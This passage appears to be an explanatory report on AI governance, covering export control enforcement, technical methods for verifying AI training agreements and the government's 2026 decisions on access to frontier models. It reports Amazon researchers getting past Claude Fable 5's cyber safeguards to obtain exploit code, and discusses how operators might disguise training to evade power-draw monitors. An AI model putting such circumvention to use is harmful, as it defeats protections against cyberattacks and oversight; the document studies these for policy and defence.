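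Companies can also influence an agency by controlling what it knows. After the Super Micro indictment, a Republican and a Democratic senator urged Lutnick to pause Nvidia's licences for China and South-East Asia. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026) quotes their warning against relying on assurances from executives "who have a financial stake in the outcome". BIS would need more visits and technical experts to avoid relying on such assurances. More money would help with that, but it would not stop a political superior from closing a case.

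The United Arab Emirates gained easier access to American AI chips after Emirati investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into the Trump family's cryptocurrency businesses. Warren's more serious insinuation is that these investments influenced the decision, though her letter doesn't show that they did. Still, an agency whose superiors have such interests will find it hard to convince other governments that it bases its decisions on security.

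### Keeping secrets

BIS holds information that companies and spies want, including exporters' designs, customer lists and intelligence about suspicious buyers. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the emails of Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, while her department was tightening the chip controls. International inspectors are targets too. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

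Protecting information can make it harder to use well. The classified website that holds BIS's reports protects them from spies but also keeps them from officials who need them to judge an application. Outsiders can't easily tell how well an agency protects its information, because it rarely announces thefts and may not know about them.

### Inspectorates and AI testing institutes

Other agencies that monitor dangerous technologies differ greatly in size and legal power. The figures below are approximate, except those for BIS, and most date from 2024 or 2025.

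| Body | Yearly budget | People | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | $235 million | 299 enforcement posts, plus licensing and other staff | Refuse licences, seize goods, fine companies, make arrests |
| IAEA safeguards | €160 million | 300 inspectors | Inspect nuclear sites and report violations |
| OPCW | €80 million | Fewer than 500 staff | Inspect declared chemical plants and investigate alleged attacks |
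| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | $2 million, including members' meetings | 4 staff | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | None of its own; tests models that companies share |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million in its first year | A few dozen staff | None of its own; tests models that companies share |

BIS's enforcement unit has less money than the IAEA spends on safeguards, even though it covers thousands of kinds of goods while the IAEA concentrates on nuclear material. But BIS can punish an American company directly, while the IAEA can only report a state to other states. Both also get help that their own budgets don't cover. BIS works with the FBI and customs officers, and the IAEA uses satellite pictures and intelligence that governments have paid for.

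The nuclear and chemical inspectorates have specialised laboratories and decades of practice in analysing samples. The four people supporting the biological treaty mostly organise meetings and collect reports from governments. More money alone would not allow them to inspect laboratories, because the treaty's members have never given them the right to enter one.

The British institute has recruited researchers from leading AI companies, so it probably has more technical skill in AI than any of the older bodies. Its top advertised salaries are around £145,000, far below what those companies pay. It and its American counterpart depend on developers' cooperation for much of their access to unreleased models, so they are in a weak position to report bad findings.

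International bodies face political pressure too. In April 2002 the United States organised a vote to remove José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, after threatening the organisation's funding. The United States accused him of bad management, while Bustani said he was removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Membership would have brought inspectors into Iraq as Washington was preparing its case for war. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get the job back. The United States also pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, which gives it influence over an agency that has to judge American allies as well as rivals.

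### Measuring capacity directly

A larger budget improves enforcement only if the agency can act on what it finds. Suppose BIS now discovers 25 of every 100 smuggling schemes and pursues them all. If doubling its staff let it discover 40, but its superiors blocked half the cases, it would pursue only 20. Nobody knows the real numbers, but this is why reports of blocked investigations matter as much as the request for 370 more enforcement posts. A bigger budget for the IAEA would likewise not have changed how governments treated its findings on Iraq in 2003.

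Undercover tests can show more about an agency's capacity than staff numbers do. In 2007 congressional investigators invented a company with no employees and little more than a rented mailbox, then applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive materials. The commission granted it within 28 days without visiting. The investigators altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity and arranged to buy enough material to be dangerous. They also applied to Maryland, which runs its own licensing. The state had far less money than the federal government, but its officials asked to see the premises first, so the investigators withdrew the application.

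## Tests of technical verification for AI agreements

Researchers have begun testing ways to monitor AI chips by playing an operator who wants to train a model in secret. Most of these tests involve a single chip or a cooperative company, but monitoring under a treaty would have to cover millions of chips and work even if a hostile state tried to defeat it.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Neither would have to stop building more capable models, but each would get some warning of what the other was attempting. A jointly run secretariat would compare operators' records with lists of chips and ask for access if something did not match. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, assumes that both governments would value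 the warning. A government that expected a short lead to become permanent would rather surprise its rival, even if better sensors were available.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. To reach the threshold in 90 days, an operator would need about 32,000 chips:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

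An inspector would have to establish where such chips are, what they are doing, and that no group this large is missing from the records.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. The layers are designed for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months.

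| Layer | What inspectors would rely on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records that chips keep of their own activity | Chips may not be secure enough, and some may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that intercept data moving between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Physical measurements, compared with declared work | Inspectors need separate, trusted computers to re-run samples |
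| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other governments cannot easily check the evidence |

A cheater has to get past every layer of verification. If three checks each missed a violation 30 percent of the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³). The benefit would be smaller if the checks shared a weakness, such as a component from the same untrusted supplier.

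Baker and colleagues think that, with relatively little preparation, states could start using the three layers that depend on people. They expect the three technical layers to remain open to circumvention until engineers make substantial progress on many problems.

### Locating the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centres. Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new one there and follow it to a registered building. Governments would declare the chips they already had, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to check that they were not moved. This could begin immediately if governments allowed the visits. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because inspectors can count them exactly. However,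 operators would need to prove what had happened to any they scrapped.

Chips could also report their location remotely. A server whose position is known would send a chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key stored inside and send it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and have to travel both ways, so

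maximum distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in a nearby Malaysian data centre, this rules out Beijing, which is about 4,500 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. A chip that takes 45 milliseconds to reply might be in Beijing, or in Malaysia on a busy network. Using several servers in different places would narrow the area.

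This check suits export controls better than it suits the agreement between the United States and China. An exporter mainly wants to know whether a chip has left Malaysia for China, and 1,000 km is precise enough for that. A treaty inspector would already know that many of the chips are in China and would want to know what they are used for. The imprecision could still make the check easier to accept, since it would not reveal the exact location of a military data centre to a rival.

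The location check also works only if nobody extracts the chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this check.

### Recognising training from its power use

A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it answers users' questions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether an inspector could use this difference to find hidden training. A sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, ran a model or trained one. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the recordings of permitted work alone (idling and running a model), so that it would flag anything that differed from them.

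The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. In recordings from a separate day, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds of their start. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. According to Kimpson, two earlier studies identified training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, using software that had learned from labelled examples. That software did worse against some disguises that were not among those examples.

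These are good results for a small experiment. The model had only 168 million weights and ran on one chip, while leading models are thousands of times larger and run on thousands of chips. Kimpson also did not test an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise to beat the monitor. The monitor works only if the original recording of permitted work is complete and accurate, and a corrupted recording can make it fail without any sign. Inspectors would therefore need tight control over how the recording is made.

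False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed training. If 32,000 chips each produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 3,600 an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could be different. Because a training run above the threshold would keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, inspectors could look for alarms on many chips at once instead of investigating every alarm. They would still have to rule out innocent causes that affect many chips together, such as a software update.

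The draft paper *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating. But if operators can blame every anomaly on a fault, monitoring won't deter cheating. The draft recommends testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing beforehand on how to investigate anomalies, with the operator disclosing more at each stage until the cause is clear.

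The pattern of a data centre's electricity use is more informative than the amount. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much undeclared work chips could be doing. The limit becomes much tighter when inspectors combine the readings with re-runs of declared work, other on-site measurements and restrictions on how operators may use the chips.

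### Fingerprinting data and re-running work

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would compute a hash of all the data passing through. A hash is a short code that anyone with the data can reproduce but nobody can use to work out the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, inspectors would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility that could check it without showing it to the inspectors.

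To protect the operator, the design includes an optical splitter that gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors. The operator can then confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with.

Inspectors would need to check surprisingly few records. If a fraction f of the records is false and they check k at random, then

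chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If one record in every thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed is the same whether the data centre produced a million records or a trillion. If false records were ten times rarer, inspectors would need about ten times as many checks to have the same chance of finding one.

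Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, though they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would monitor only the boundary of the data centre, so it would make the results of secret work hard to get out but wouldn't directly stop the work inside.

Someone has to repeat the calculation to check whether the recorded data came from the declared work. An operator will not want to put its model on an inspector's computer, and an inspector has little reason to trust the operator's. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply computers it trusts, with the work repeated on both sets and the results compared in a controlled, confidential way. Exact comparison is difficult because AI chips can produce slightly different outputs for the same calculation. Designers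 have to allow for this without accepting differences large enough to hide something.

Scher and Thiergart think one of the most promising approaches is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. During training, chips have to share their adjustments to the model's weights repeatedly. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of adjustments could take up 2 terabytes, whereas a thousand-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could then serve customers but would be little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart believe that small changes to existing technology would probably be enough. Inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would have to keep checking the cables, and companies could no longer freely switch those chips between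 training and serving customers.

Mathematical proofs might eventually replace some of this equipment. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so an operator could prove that a training run stayed below the threshold while keeping the model and its data secret. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue that this could work for the largest models in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). They also point out that rules based on training compute currently rely on companies to report it truthfully. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies cryptographic proofs of training as still needing research and development.

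### Searching for undeclared chips

Verification equipment in declared data centres would be useless if a state had a large data centre that inspectors did not know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that they focus most on monitoring known chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls.

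Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings of that size to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which identified facilities holding only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI focused on large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency should do better. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to particular companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

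Insiders may reveal what satellites miss, as Vladimir Pasechnik did when he exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 87 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). With only 20 people, it falls to about 18 percent. Fear would lower both figures in a repressive state, so insider reporting would tend to work better against the more open of two rivals.

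### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Governments have long limited what inspectors can learn. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes precautions such as escorting inspectors, examining their equipment on arrival and barring cameras from sending live pictures abroad. It also quotes the IAEA as reporting no substantiated case since 1970 of anyone disclosing safeguards information without authorisation.

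An AI inspectorate could go further by collecting less information, an approach called minimal disclosure. This requires designers to measure how much a check reveals. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018) proposes such a measure for nuclear warhead inspections, taking into account what the inspector already knows.

Information is usually measured in bits. Telling inspectors whether a data centre stayed below the threshold reveals at most one bit, while telling them which of 1,000 equally likely levels its total falls in reveals about ten (log₂ 1,000). Weekly yes-or-no answers could together reveal up to 52 bits a year, perhaps enough to show when a laboratory starts and finishes its training runs.

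Daley reports that recent work on minimal disclosure demonstrated a way to measure and reduce such leakage in six limited verification tasks. The work doesn't show that a whole inspection system could do the same against a state that combines the answers with satellite pictures, job advertisements and stolen documents. Still, governments can compare two methods much more easily if they can measure what each reveals.

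In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI did not want to show Google its questions, and Google did not want to hand over the model's weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how they used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. Both sides approved the code that would run there, then sent in the questions and weights in encrypted form. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results of its run.

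This shows that two parties can carry out a test together while each keeps a secret. But the enclave belonged to Google, which wanted the test to succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. It adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, so even a perfectly confidential test could miss a dangerous ability.

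Inspected governments would also want to know what information had left the enclave. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system that releases a user's data only after recording its contents, the recipient and the reason. This made tasks on an H100 take about 0.5 percent longer. They designed the system to protect customers' privacy, but a similar log could help a government check that inspectors had taken only what the treaty allowed.

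### How better methods erode a threshold

Even perfect measurements of compute would lose value over time as training methods become more efficient. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of capability after t years is

C(t) = C(0) ÷ 6ᵗ

What took 10²⁶ operations when governments signed the agreement would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years later.

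| Years after signing | Operations needed for the same capability | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

Satellites would reliably find the first of these clusters, but the one needed a year later would be too small for them. The project would probably also need fewer people, so fewer could report it. The estimated rate is an average, and the compute needed for some capabilities may fall more slowly, but even if the true rate were half as high, the threshold would remain useful for only a few years.

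Anthropic's record in 2026 suggests that a fixed threshold would not keep catching the newest and most capable models, even though developers usually spend more compute on them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. An agreement with a 10²⁶ threshold would not have required Anthropic to declare those models, and outsiders would probably have misjudged which models it covered.

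Another problem Daley mentions is that some models become more capable when they spend longer working on an answer, which uses compute after training and may not involve a new training run. Daley considers training compute reasonable to monitor for now but not a permanent measure of capability.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts review the threshold regularly and lower it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. It recommends that regulators be able to do this quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act without Parliament's full approval. In a treaty between rivals, however, each change might need both governments' consent. A lower threshold would also bring many more companies and universities under inspection. After three years, it might cover clusters of 150 chips,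 about the size that some American universities already use for research.

Another response is to restrict the research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, some aimed at secret projects and others at declared laboratories. Such restrictions address the cause of the erosion, but ideas are much harder to inspect than chips. Inspectors might have to monitor what scientists work on, which many researchers would find far more intrusive than a meter on a power cable.

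Inspectors could also monitor how a company divides its compute instead of looking for individual training runs. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's total may be informative even when no single run is large. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their chip use and publish what share goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share is 66 percent for a company working at full speed and 20 percent for one that has agreed to slow down. They concede that basic logging would not be robust enough but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

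An error of 6 percent would be small enough to tell those two companies apart but too large for Daley's agreement. For a company with a million H100s, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, almost twice as many as a 10²⁶ run would need. Governments therefore have to decide what they want to learn before anyone can say whether a method is accurate enough.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that each figure reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a scientist. The two countries did not agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

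Daley fears that AI could make this problem worse. Software that detects forbidden training runs can also extract other information from the same data, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI. A government that expects this will release less data, which makes inspectors less certain and allows politicians who oppose the agreement to demand more access before they will support it. More access makes the inspected government more afraid of spying, and the cycle repeats.

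In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis makes cheating easier to detect but can also reduce how much monitoring the other state will tolerate. If the second effect is larger, a deal becomes harder to reach. Daley's argument is a good reason not to assume that every improvement in Kimpson's monitor would make a treaty more likely. But it does not show that the second effect will be larger, and no experiment has measured both effects in the same system.

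Designers can reply that the danger depends on what inspectors keep. A recording of a chip's power use may reveal more as AI improves. If the equipment deletes the recording and passes on only a yes or no, future software will have much less to analyse. Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected government should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Spies could still use other sources, but if they already know how many chips a country has, an inspection that confirms the number reveals little more.

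Daley also recommends agreeing on how to test claims that someone could cheat. Independent teams would try to reproduce a suspected weakness and report how likely cheating was to succeed, while keeping the method secret. Opponents could then no longer treat every imaginable trick as proof that the agreement was worthless. Some would still reject any remaining risk, and they might be right if a single undetected training run could decide who dominated the world.

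If inspectors discover a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the other government learns it has been cheated but gets no warning. The hashing system would therefore have to include checks during training as well as afterwards. Daley wants states to agree in advance on a series of responses, starting with closer inspection and escalating to loss of market access.

It's also unclear who should do the checking. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that in arms control agreements between two parties, 58 of 61 verification mechanisms had the parties inspect each other. The joint secretariat that Daley imagines would therefore be unusual. Cankaya's proposal, in which each side uses its own trusted computers, is closer to how rivals have usually verified agreements.

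Scientists could begin testing verification systems together before their governments are ready to sign an agreement. An international group of seismologists and other experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries might develop methods that both trust. Two decades would be far too long for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing, which could start separately in each country.

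The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that building a verification system that works at scale may take a few years of intense effort. It doubts that companies working alone would reach the security that states demand in arms control. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if governments agreed today to pause training, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. David is not an expert, but Scher and Thiergart similarly thought that most of the methods they examined needed years of research and that physical access could often replace them. Many of the same methods would work for domestic regulation, so a government could try them on its own companies without waiting for a rival to agree.

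## Who decides on access to powerful AI models in practice

In 2026 the US government began deciding which American AI models the public could use, though no law had been written for that purpose. Companies made similar decisions, sometimes about the same models. The decisions differed in who made them, on what authority, and whether anyone else could overturn them.

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Legal basis | Who could overturn it |
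|---|---|---|---|
| February–March: bar Anthropic from military work | President Trump and the defence secretary | Two procurement laws | Federal courts |
| April: withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public | Anthropic | Ownership of the model | Nobody outside the company |
| 2 June: invite companies to give the government early access | President Trump | Executive order | A president or Congress |
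| 12 June: make Anthropic withdraw two models | Commerce Department | Export control law | Commerce, or a court on narrow grounds |
| 26 June: limit the first release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None needed | OpenAI, at the risk of an order like Anthropic's |
| 29 September: accept outside audits | The White House and AI companies | None, because the accord is voluntary | The companies or the White House |

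### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair their software first. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic also published a 244-page document about the model's abilities, the first time it had published such a document without putting the model on sale, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

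Simon Willison, a software developer who does not work for Anthropic, thought the company's decision to restrict Claude Mythos to security researchers sounded necessary. He noted that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Epoch AI's later review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

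Anthropic's caution therefore seems reasonable. But the company also decided who got a head start on repairs, and a hospital or foreign bank that it left out had nowhere to appeal. Anthropic also could not stop a competitor from releasing a similar model a few months later.

### Early access for the government

Two months later, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on early government access to such models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and help it choose which "trusted partners" get access next.

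The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government. But the test doesn't cover biology, so a model that is good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking could escape the designation. A company also can't use the order to challenge the NSA's decision in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not have introduced licensing by order without an existing law to support it. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an existing law to achieve much the same result for one company.

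### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. They are the same model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

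On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours.

The two sides disagree about how dangerous Amazon's discovery was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and wanted its product back, but it named the models, so others could repeat the tests. The government, by contrast, had not published its order or its reasons when Just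 Security examined the case.

Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, Commerce either acted without consulting its own experts or had reasons it has not explained.

The legal basis was also doubtful, because using a model may not count as an export, even under the "deemed export" rule for foreigners inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who asks Fable a question never sees its weights or code, and that BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce's letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from all countries.

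Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer might itself count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. That would justify blocking such answers, but would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

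No court had settled these questions by the time Commerce lifted the order. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from most of the court review that agency decisions normally face. Anthropic negotiated instead. On 26 June, in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Commerce let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable the next day, after 19 days without it.

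By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work beside official testers and computing power for their research. The executive order had described such cooperation as voluntary, but Anthropic made these promises in the same announcement that reported the end of the controls.

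Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026) called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had used neither a formal test nor an agreed threshold. Supporters of the order could answer that emergency powers must work quickly and that a needless 19-day shutdown does less damage than a successful attack on a power grid. This is a fair argument for a temporary power, but it doesn't explain why, as Rozenshtein reports, the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

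Days before the order, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the limits he wanted on that power: officials would rely on outside assessments, consider only four specific risks and face safeguards against political favouritism. Commerce acted on one of those risks, cybersecurity, and on a report from outside Anthropic. But the report came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so the assessor was hardly neutral, and there were no safeguards against favouritism.

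### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, at first only to a small group of partners, and gave the government their names. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. According to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the models for general release.

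OpenAI could legally have refused, but the government had shut down a competitor's best product two weeks earlier, and there was no formal order to challenge in court.

The administration finished its framework for early access in early August but did not publish it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that only participating companies know the details. These companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Conner (2026) describes the result as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. It is still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on such sharing for its tests.

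In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together let the president decide what standards models must meet, who sees them early and when the public gets them, though no single step created a licensing system. He says secret rules could let an administration give its own party early access before an election and deny it to the opposition, but gives no evidence that this has happened.

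Conner's think tank usually opposes the Trump administration, but he accepts that another president might also have restricted Mythos. The free-market R Street Institute criticised the June order, arguing that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a good objection to controls on published weights, but it is less convincing about Fable, because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers and could switch off access within hours.

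### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a company may restrict how a government uses the company's model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military was using the model.

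In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated how AI could expand surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill people on its own. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

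Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and a judge in San Francisco suspended the measures later that month. On 27 August the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair hearing. The government justified its three actions only with a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after taking two of them. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

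The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a risk under a second law, which a court in Washington had to consider separately. According to MeriTalk, the court refused to suspend the label in April, saying that judges should not manage how the military obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Its final ruling, on 25 September, went against the company, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the judges split two to one, and the majority thought the Pentagon had enough reason to consider Claude a security risk.

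After the two rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors did for it, but it could not stop contractors from using Claude elsewhere. Anthropic was considering a further challenge to the September ruling, and Axios expected the government to appeal the August one (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The Pentagon has a good case that elected leaders, rather than an unelected company like Anthropic, should decide how the armed forces fight. But it could have protected that principle by choosing another supplier, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified work almost immediately. A company's refusal also binds only that company. If one supplier forbids mass surveillance and another allows every lawful use, the second will get the contract, so a lasting ban has to come from Congress.

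Courts thoroughly examined only this one of these decisions. They forced the government to produce its evidence, but that took almost seven months, longer than some AI models remain the best available.

### The accord and the cryptography request

On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration calls AI of every kind "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

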